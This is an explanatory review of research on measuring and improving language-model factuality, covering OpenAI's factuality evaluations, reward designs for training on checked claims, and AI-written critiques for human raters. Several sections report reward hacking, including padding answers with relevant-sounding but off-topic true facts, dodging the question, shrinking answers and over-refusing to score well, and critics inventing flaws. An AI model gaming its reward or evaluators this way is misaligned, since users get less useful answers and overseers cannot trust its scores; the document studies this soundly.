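In its later tests, OpenAI relied heavily on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It removed identifying information and reran the conversations with new models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes the company's finding that GPT-5.4's claims were 33 per cent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers 18 per cent less likely to contain any error.

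The two measures differed more for the next model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it made more claims per answer. If errors are independent, an answer with ten claims, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, contains an error 65 per cent of the time. If the 23 per cent means a fall in the error rate per claim, each claim's chance of being wrong drops to 7.7 per cent. An answer with ten claims then contains an error 55 per cent of the time, but an answer with 12 or 13 claims still contains one about 63 per cent of the time.

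OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a faster model and adds two sets of prompts, one of fact-heavy prompts that represent ordinary use and one of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, uses the same three sets and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60 per cent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on each.

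OpenAI reports less for its most capable models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) use only conversations that users flagged. They give the share of answers with any error and the share that repeat the flagged error. Neither measure counts the correct claims in an answer, so a model could improve on both by saying less.

The table compares the factuality sections of these five cards.

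| Card | Prompts | Grader described | Human validation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | Flagged by users | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | All three sets | Language model with web access | No |
| GPT-5.6, July | Flagged by users | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 update, August | All three sets | Language model with web access | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Flagged by users | No | No |

OpenAI may have validated these graders without publishing the results. The 75 per cent agreement from 2025 may not apply to them, because the graders may have changed and the prompts are harder. In the July card, OpenAI mentions a weakness in a different automatic judge, which flags fabricated facts in simulated ChatGPT conversations. It has "lower precision", meaning that more of its flags are false alarms, but OpenAI gives no figure.

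The tests can still produce results unflattering to OpenAI. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, although it still did better than the August model. Its answers to a set of health questions were about 12 per cent shorter, so shorter answers don't guarantee fewer errors.

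Using flagged conversations also gives lay users a new role in deciding which errors the test covers. An error that sounds right to everyone never gets flagged, and Hosking and colleagues found that errors are especially hard to notice in assertive answers. Users can also flag a true statement by mistake, and OpenAI doesn't say in the cards whether anybody checks the flags before counting a repeated statement as an error. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that the selection may also slightly favour new models, because older models are already known to have failed on these prompts.

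## Two ways of training a model on checked claims

OpenAI describes its factuality graders as tools for measuring models, but developers can also train a model on a checker's verdicts. In an early example, Katherine Tian and others (2023) had a language model write several answers to the same question, scored the answers with FActScore, and paired them to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Labellers produce similar preference pairs for RLHF, but here software picked the better answer.

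The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. For a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

−log σ( β log[ π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ] )

π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. Training makes the preferred answer more likely than it was at the start, relative to the rejected one.

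Chen and colleagues at Meta used DPO as a baseline. They had a model write ten answers to each question and paired the two with the largest gap in factual precision, but only if their lengths differed by no more than about 10 per cent. Without that limit, the model learns to be brief. The preferred answer tends to be the shorter one, because leaving out a false statement makes an answer both shorter and more precise.

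DPO also learns from a fixed set of answer pairs that the model wrote before training. As the model changes, it can start making mistakes that the old pairs don't cover. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new answers that the model writes throughout training, but it needs a fast checker and a reward that the model can't easily exploit.

### Correct facts about the wrong subject

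Chen and colleagues wanted to improve models that reason at length before answering, because these were making more factual errors than ordinary models. Across six sets of questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason this way. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers focused on mathematics and coding and neglected factuality.

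A model can raise its factual precision by saying less, as with the library answer, or by changing the subject. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an early experiment, researchers asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost no information about Wildes.

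The final reward for an answer therefore has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore finds supported. The first part is factual precision, slightly modified, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judges the answer better than its own answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and on B. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

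The table compares the rewards for an answer with one correct claim and an answer with twenty claims, two of them unsupported.

| Reward | One claim, no errors | Twenty claims, two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision, F/T | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Modified precision, F/(T + 1) | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| With detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| With detail, λ = 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, if only the longer answer beats the reference | 0.51 | 0.99 |

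Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also favors longer answers, even before the detail term is applied. A flawless answer with n claims scores n/(n + 1), so an answer with one claim scores at most 0.5. An answer with twenty claims, nine of them wrong, scores 11/21, or 0.52. The effect fades as answers get longer, since an answer with ten correct claims already scores 0.91.

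The formula also determines when adding another claim pays off. If the new claim has probability p of being supported, it raises the modified precision on average when:

(F + p)/(T + 2) > F/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > F/(T + 1)

A model with one supported claim gains by adding any claim with a better than even chance of being supported. With 18 supported claims out of 20, it needs to be at least 86 per cent sure of a new claim. The detail term lowers that threshold to 85 per cent if λ is 0.01, and to 77 per cent if λ is 0.1. A larger λ therefore makes the model include claims it is less sure of.

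### Making the checker fast enough

The researchers had about 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning, and the model wrote four answers to each. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the four and makes those above the average more likely. At VeriScore's original speed of two minutes per answer, checking all 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days.

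Meta's version sends all the sentences of an answer to the extraction model together, then runs the searches and claim checks in parallel. At five seconds per answer, checking takes 22 hours instead of the 22 days. This speed requires a lot of hardware. The checker ran on 32 H100 graphics processors, as many as the researchers used to update the model.

### What each part of the reward did

Chen and colleagues trained the same model with different parts of the reward switched on. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. All figures are averages over the six sets of questions.

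| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

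The paper's main result comes from the "precision and judge" model, which had a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower and made 23 per cent more supported claims. The detail term was switched off for this model, so it did not contribute to the 23 per cent increase.

The table also doesn't fit the researchers' warning that rewarding precision alone leads to much shorter, less detailed answers. The precision-only model made more supported claims than the starting model, and its total number of claims fell only from about 46 to 40. The extra 1 in the denominator may explain this, because it removes most of the incentive to write very short answers. The warning would still apply to precision calculated without the extra 1.

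The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but GPT-4o judged its answers the worst. The model had filled them with general statements that were true but not very relevant. A developer who looked only at the factuality scores would probably have chosen this model. VeriScore can't detect this kind of padding, just as FActScore couldn't detect a biography that repeated one trivial fact.

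With the judge included, online training beat DPO on quality, with a win rate of 54.4 per cent against 37.8, at almost the same precision (68.1 per cent against 67.8). Most of the gap in win rate may have nothing to do with online training, because the DPO pairs were based on precision and ignored relevance. The online model trained on precision alone is a fairer comparison, and its win rate was 43.5 per cent. By that measure, about a third of the improvement in win rate came from switching to online training and two-thirds from adding the judge.

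The largest gain was on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions. Precision rose from 22.2 to 54.8 per cent, and supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2. The model couldn't search the web when answering, and it probably didn't learn many new facts about these subjects from 4,000 unrelated questions, so some of the gain probably came from choosing safer, more general facts. The win rate on this set was 47.1 per cent, below the starting model's 50, which fits that explanation.

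The researchers did no human validation, citing the cost. Language models produced both the factuality scores and the win rates, so the study can't show whether human fact-checkers would find the same improvement.

### Full marks unless something is contradicted

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) describes a simpler reward that checks the answer as a whole. This binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if no part of the answer contradicts the retrieved evidence and 0 otherwise. The method was first published in October 2025.

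In the October 2025 version, the researchers saved up to ten web pages for each question before training and dropped questions with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a search program picked eight passages from the saved pages, and the language model Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole answer in a single pass. A claim that the passages didn't mention couldn't lower the reward.

Unlike Meta's rule, this one does not penalize claims for lacking evidence. The full answer about the Marlow Street library would score 0, because a newspaper archive contradicts the claim that the library closed for two years. Without that claim, the answer would score 1, even though it still names the wrong architect and mentions the canary. Under Meta's modified precision, the full answer scores 2/5. Removing the closure raises the score to 2/4, and also removing the canary raises it to 2/3. The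 binary reward gives the model no reason to drop the canary, which is true but unrecorded, but the same would hold if the model had made the canary up.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each reward. The first two rows of the table show errors as a share of claims for long answers and as a share of questions for short ones. In the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard tests, a language model judges the overall quality of the answers.

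| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Errors on short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

These averages match the 2026 version's figures of 39.3 per cent fewer hallucinations in long answers and 54.4 per cent fewer in short ones. The general tests also cover mathematics, coding and following instructions, and neither reward changed those scores much.

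The researchers also tried rewarding the model for high scores from a language-model judge, with no fact-checking step. The error rate in long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. In one example, correcting a factual error barely changed the judge's score, because the judge gave more weight to how thorough the answer was. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that lay raters gave little weight to factual errors in their overall scores.

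The binary reward's advantage over VeriScore is less certain because the VeriScore comparison seems to have had no safeguard for relevance. Meta's researchers saw quality fall when they rewarded precision alone, and adding a judge fixed the problem. The experiment therefore shows that a binary reward does better than VeriScore by itself, which is a weaker result than beating Meta's combined reward.

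The second feature is a rule to stop training if the score on any test of general usefulness fell by more than 10 per cent. The rule is sensible, but it means the general scores partly reflect when the researchers stopped, so they don't show the effect of training longer with the reward. The researchers stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, while other runs typically lasted 2,000. With more training, the VeriScore model might have made fewer errors, probably with a further loss of quality.

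The researchers also tested three intermediate designs to see which feature of the reward mattered:

- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5, still reduced the quality of answers.
- Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict led the model to add correct but less relevant statements.
- Having the same language model rate factuality from 0 to 10 led the model to adopt whatever style that judge preferred.

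Ignoring missing evidence or using a pass mark was therefore not enough. The researchers conclude that the judge has to assess the whole answer and give no partial credit. Padding is then pointless, because an extra true statement can't raise a score that is already 1.

### What false alarms would do to long answers

The obvious worry about an all-or-nothing rule is that a long answer gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a checker judged claims one at a time and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of true ones, independently of each other. An answer with n true claims would then fail with probability:

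1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 18 per cent for ten claims, 33 per cent for twenty and 64 per cent for fifty. A reward based on precision would lose only about 2 per cent of its value in each case. Under the binary rule, the model would learn that long answers usually fail even when entirely true.

In the actual check, Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer once and gives one verdict, so there aren't fifty separate chances of a false alarm. It is also instructed to fail an answer only for a clear contradiction, and to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences. A false alarm may come from a mistaken web page, in which case every answer that states the true fact will fail, regardless of length.

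A single pass can also be too lenient with long answers, because the more claims an answer makes, the more of them are likely to go unchecked. Eight passages of 512 tokens each come to about 4,000 tokens, which can't cover fifty varied claims.

The results for biographies suggest that the model kept most of the useful detail. After training, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims it dropped were therefore ones the checker would have rejected.

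This result depended on a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the researchers reduced the penalty's weight β from 0.003 to 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. This October 2025 experiment shows that models can cheat the reward by being vaguer or briefer if the penalty is too weak, although the researchers' plain-language summary from 2026 says they can't.

The 2026 version includes a theoretical argument that the binary reward preserves the model's range of error-free answers. A standard result for training with this kind of penalty helps explain it. The best possible model under a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to:

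π₀(y|x) × exp( r(y)/β )

A binary reward sets r to 1 for every answer that passes, so training multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by the same factor and preserves their ratios. With a precision reward, the probabilities of some error-free answers would increase more than others.

But training that follows the formula exactly can still shorten the model's answers on average, even though it preserves the passing answers. Suppose the original model writes two-claim and twenty-claim answers equally often, and each claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. A perfect checker would pass 90 per cent of the short answers but only 36 per cent of the long ones, so 72 per cent of passing answers would be short, compared with half of the original answers.

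### When refusing pays as well as being right

The binary reward gives full marks for "I don't know". This had a large effect on short questions. The table is calculated from the researchers' error rates, refusal rates and accuracy on attempted questions. PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
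|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Declined | 8% | 55% | 1% | 28% |

On PopQA, the model declined to answer 47 more of every 100 questions than before training, and gave only about two fewer correct answers. On GPQA, it declined 26 more and gave nearly five fewer correct answers. Some loss is unavoidable on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right by luck. When the researchers made the model answer every question, it did about as well as before training (20.6 per cent against 20.2 on PopQA), so it had not lost knowledge.

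The reward alone doesn't explain why the model still answered some questions. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average and declining earns 1, so declining is never worse. According to the researchers, keeping the answers it was confident about let the model raise its reward while changing as little as possible. This explanation depends on the same penalty that kept the model's long answers from becoming too short.

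A reward with three levels would deal with this more directly. If a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, then an answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, which is better than refusing whenever p is above 50 per cent. A developer could raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for wrong answers. This works for short questions with known answers, but a long answer can be partly right and partly wrong, so a single choice between answering and refusing is too crude.

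### Teaching a model which parts to doubt

*Only Say What You Know* describes calibration-aware generation, in which the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and bases its answer mainly on the reliable steps. The model can still consider a doubtful fact while reasoning, but it should leave that fact out of the answer or state it more cautiously.

To create the training examples, the researchers had a model answer questions and split its reasoning into steps. VeriScore measured the share of supported claims in each step, and steps below a chosen threshold got the "unreliable" label. GPT-5 then rewrote the answers to remove or soften anything that came from those steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised factual precision from 67.8 to 79.8 per cent, and GPT-5 judged that 96 per cent of the rewritten answers contained nothing new.

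The model then learned to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. Because this supervised training has no reward to maximise, the model can't find exploits by trial and error the way Meta's early model did. It will still copy the checker's mistakes. VeriScore would mark the step about the canary as unreliable, and the model would learn to label similar facts as unreliable even when they were true.

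The researchers compared their method with their own reruns of the VeriScore and binary rewards. The scores are VeriScore's F1@K, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Starting model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

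Both rewards raised Llama's score by about 6.5 points but barely changed the scores of the two smaller Qwen models. The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests of Qwen3-8B, in which the binary reward cut the number of claims in a biography by more than half without losing correct ones. If full coverage required 18 supported claims, that change would raise F1@K from about 37 to 54. In the rerun, the biography score rose from 39.9 to 40.1.

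The rerun may have used weaker training settings, and its researchers had an interest in their own method doing better. Different training questions could also matter. But the disagreement is a good reason not to treat the binary reward's large gains as typical until more independent teams have repeated the experiment. The labelled-reasoning results warrant the same caution, because VeriScore both supplied the training labels and scored the final answers.

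A separate experiment gives better evidence that the model uses its labels. Answers got longer when the researchers switched randomly chosen labels from "unreliable" to "reliable", and shorter when they did the reverse. After a second round of training for the smaller models, the three Qwen models' answers were 56 to 63 per cent shorter, but kept most of the reasoning. Training models to decline whole questions did much worse, with average scores between 24 and 44, because a refusal also withholds everything the model does know.

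### Searching once, before training

The VeriScore reward requires new searches for every answer the model generates during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Baidu that does all the checking in advance. The method is meant to bring more of the model's existing knowledge into its answers without adding claims that go beyond that knowledge.

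First, the original model answers each question eight times. Another model extracts the claims, and a checker compares them with a saved copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The researchers remove duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small "truthfulness" model to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up. They leave claims with too little evidence out of both the checklist and the training examples.

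During training, each answer earns three factual rewards:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

truthfulness = average score of the answer's claims

Recall and precision are based on counts of checklist items. If the checklist for the library contains its opening date and its architect, Edith Crane, an answer that gives only the correct date has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1. The truthfulness model covers claims that aren't on the checklist. Smaller rewards and penalties encourage good writing and the right format, and discourage excessive length.

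Li and colleagues gave half the factual weight to truthfulness and a quarter each to recall and precision. When they trained their 14-billion-parameter model with truthfulness alone, it reached a FActScore of 69.6 per cent, but on one set of questions a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37 per cent of the time. With the checklist alone, the judge preferred its answers 95 per cent of the time, but its FActScore was 48.8 per cent, barely above the original model's 46.8. The combined reward produced a FActScore of 61.2 per cent and a win rate of 94.6 per cent. The original was a base model without instruction training, though, so its answers were easy to beat on quality.

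The researchers also tested rewards that used FActScore directly, starting from an instruction-tuned model. Rewarding FActScore alone produced the highest FActScore, 57.6 per cent compared with 55.7 for the checklist method, but the win rate on the same set was only 29.6 per cent. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised the win rate to 70.3 per cent, not far below the checklist method's 79.3. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewarding detail as well as precision, and a reward can do both while still using retrieval.

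The clearest advantage is speed. With parallel processing, scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. Preparation takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results in later training runs.

However, the truthfulness model has to judge claims without evidence, like a lay rater who isn't allowed to search. It may learn to recognise what true claims usually sound like, and a model trained against it could learn to write false claims that sound the same. The improvements on FActScore and VeriScore, which check claims against evidence, suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in these experiments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also reinforce falsehoods the original model has learned, but say that the Wikipedia check reduces this risk.

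They also point out that the method deliberately teaches the model no new facts. This limits how much it can help with subjects the model knows little about. The same limit largely applies to the other methods, which mostly change which claims the model includes in its answers. Giving the model documents when it answers can help far more with such subjects. In the *Only Say What You Know* experiments, training Qwen3-8B to label its reasoning raised its biography score from 39.9 to 49.7, while giving the untrained model retrieved documents raised it to 84.4. Combining the two raised it to 86.5. On FAVA, a set of questions where the model already scored 71.2, documents alone added only two points, slightly less than the training did.

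## AI-written critiques for human raters

Training on a checker's verdicts takes lay raters out of the process. A developer can instead have raters keep judging the answers, but give them a model-written critique of each answer to read first. Developers hope that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. A rater who would miss a wrong date in a biography can look up the date if it is flagged in the critique.

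OpenAI tested AI-written critiques for human raters in 2022 and 2024, with models that are now several generations old. Later work confirmed that people report more flaws when they read critiques, but also raised doubts about how independent their verdicts remain.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. The model learned from critiques written by OpenAI's labellers.

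In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy and edit. Those with critiques listed about 50 per cent more flaws. For model-written summaries, the share in which they found any flaw rose from 54 to 78 per cent, and the average quality rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints that the summary left something out.

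The labellers might simply have accepted bad critiques, since they edited only 15 per cent of the ones they copied. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Other labellers found the flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time with critiques.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the flaws that labellers reported were real. They accepted 73 per cent of the flaws reported by labellers working alone and 71 per cent of those reported by labellers with critiques. With critiques, the number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

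These labellers had the passage in front of them, so they could check a critique by reading the relevant part. A rater judging a factual answer usually has to find the evidence first.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

A critique helps only if the model can put the flaw into words. To test whether models also detect flaws they don't explain, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's critiques, with people judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques do, the model is detecting something its critiques leave out.

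For summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, and this gap was about the same size in larger models. Results on four artificial tasks were mixed. The estimates also had the advantage on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might mark down a summary because it recognises the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor, without detecting any particular flaw. The gap therefore may not mean that the model has an explanation it fails to give.

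McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found the opposite in many cases. They trained one set of models to detect whether somebody had inserted a bug into a program, and another to write critiques. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, the critics pointed out the bug about 54 per cent of the time. Detecting and explaining therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, at least in models trained this way. If a model detects an error but can't explain it, an automatic checker can still use the detection, but a rater who reads only the critique can't.

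### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues' critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that reviews computer code. It quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them.

OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. RLHF requires people to rank critiques, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the program. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program, knowing at least one of its bugs. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or covered every serious problem.

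For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because some didn't know the relevant software libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot.

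Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80 per cent of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63 per cent of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. A rater had already noticed each of the ChatGPT bugs, so this comparison can't show how well CriticGPT finds errors that people normally miss.

OpenAI's announcement *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) claims that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means another contractor preferred the assisted person's critique in about 60 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference, so the figure doesn't measure how often people reached the right verdict.

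### More bugs found, more bugs invented

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the contractors. A critic that makes more comments is more likely to report both real bugs and nonexistent ones.

The researchers controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. For each program, the system generated 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest value of:

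reward + w × number of comments

The reward is the reward model's score for the critique, and w sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward of 1.0, and another has five comments and a reward of 0.4. If w is 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. If w is 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training.

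When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The reduction depends on contractors being able to recognise invented bugs, and OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing one.

A less prominent experiment tested whether critiques improved raters' verdicts. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one correct and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Critiques didn't significantly help. The critic was an early version, and the researchers had chosen wrong solutions that were hard to tell from correct ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that raters who see more criticism will make better decisions.

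### The evidence outside programming

CriticGPT's main results are all about code, and the paper tests it on other tasks only once. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer along with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewers said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers.

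The comparison is less impressive than it looks. The 24 per cent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6 per cent seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24 per cent of those would be 6 per cent of the total. Reviewers who had just read a criticism may also have been more inclined to find fault. The paper doesn't report how many of the problems were factual errors, so the test provides little evidence about factuality.

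Later work has still focused mainly on code. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that an OpenAI model now reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that over 80 per cent of developers' reactions are positive. The model does much better when it has all the surrounding code than when it has only the changed lines. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, warns that developers may rely on it too much. Other research does without human raters. In *DeepCritic* (2025), for example, the critiques are meant to help models correct their own answers.

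### Critiques of answers about climate change

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to ordinary fact-checking. In autumn 2023, they collected short answers from seven language models to 300 questions about climate change. The 32 raters all had at least an undergraduate degree in a related field, so they weren't typical lay raters. Three of them rated each answer, and the instructions discouraged long research.

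GPT-4 wrote a critique for each quality the raters judged. For accuracy and other matters of content, it first picked one to three key statements from the answer and named a Wikipedia article. It then selected the three most relevant paragraphs for each statement and had to quote from them when it disagreed with the answer.

The table shows the average ratings of GPT-4's own answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

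| Quality | Raters who had never seen critiques | No critiques now, but some in earlier work | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Stating uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |

Completeness fell the most, perhaps because a critic can always find something that a four-sentence answer leaves out. For example, one critique of an answer about how much cows contribute to climate change was that it didn't mention ways to reduce emissions, which weren't part of the question. The instructions may have encouraged such critiques, because they told GPT-4 to express its disagreement and to write "No Critique" only if it fully agreed.

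The study had no reference labels for these answers, so raters may have given lower ratings because they found more real problems or because GPT-4's critiques made them judge more harshly. Bulian and colleagues give several reasons to think the problems were real.

Their best evidence is a test on 30 answers that they wrote themselves, each with a specific flaw. A majority of the three raters identified the flaw in 18 answers (60 per cent) without critiques and 23 (77 per cent) with them. Raters had to pick the right kind of flaw from a list, so they couldn't score well just by being harsh. But all 30 answers had a flaw, so the test couldn't show how often critiques lead raters to reject sound answers.

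That matters a great deal when most answers are sound. If q is the share of answers with a flaw, critiques reduce the total number of wrong verdicts only when:

q × (rise in flaws caught) > (1 − q) × (rise in false alarms)

In this test, critiques raised the share of flaws caught by 17 points. If one answer in ten has a flaw, critiques with that effect do more harm than good when the share of sound answers that raters reject also rises by more than about 2 points. If half of the answers have a flaw, the limit is 17 points.

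Bulian and colleagues also argue that raters didn't follow critiques blindly, because those who found a critique unhelpful gave higher ratings. This suggests that raters rejected some critiques, but not that the critiques they rejected were false. A rater convinced by a false critique would also call it helpful and give a low rating.

Raters who had seen critiques in earlier work reported more problems than raters who had never seen them, even when both groups worked without critiques. Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that raters learn from critiques. About three-quarters of the fall in accuracy ratings had already appeared in the group with earlier exposure, so most of the fall didn't depend on seeing a critique of the answer being rated. These raters may have learned what to look for, or may just have become stricter. The researchers acknowledge that false critiques may have convinced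 some raters, and say that the problem needs more research.

### Critiques that a rater can't check

Suppose a lay rater is judging the answer about the Marlow Street library and reads two critiques. One correctly objects that Edith Crane's business partner designed the building. The other wrongly objects that the library opened in 1913. Both are stated confidently and the rater doesn't know the building, so without evidence the rater can only judge which sounds more believable. Lay raters already make this judgement badly when they read the original answer, and now a second machine-written text influences it.

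A programmer can test a critique of code by running the code, and a reader can test a critique of a summary by comparing the summary with the passage. A quote from a source gives a rater a similar check only if it addresses the disputed claim. In the climate study, annotators found that the selected Wikipedia paragraphs fully supported only 12 per cent of GPT-4's key statements and gave no support to about a third. The quoted source can also be wrong, like the website that credits Crane.

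Training a critic on lay ratings could make matters worse. If raters can't verify critiques, the critic earns a high reward for sounding right, as Wen and colleagues' models did when they invented statistics. OpenAI partly avoids this by inserting bugs, so the contractors know about at least one real flaw. A developer could do the same with factual answers by changing a date or a name and rewarding critics that catch the change, although raters would still struggle to spot errors the critic invented.

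A shared critique can also make raters' mistakes more alike, which weakens the benefit of averaging. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique of it. The original reviewers had rated the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four ratings, we can't tell whether the critique corrected people's errors or just pulled them towards one opinion.

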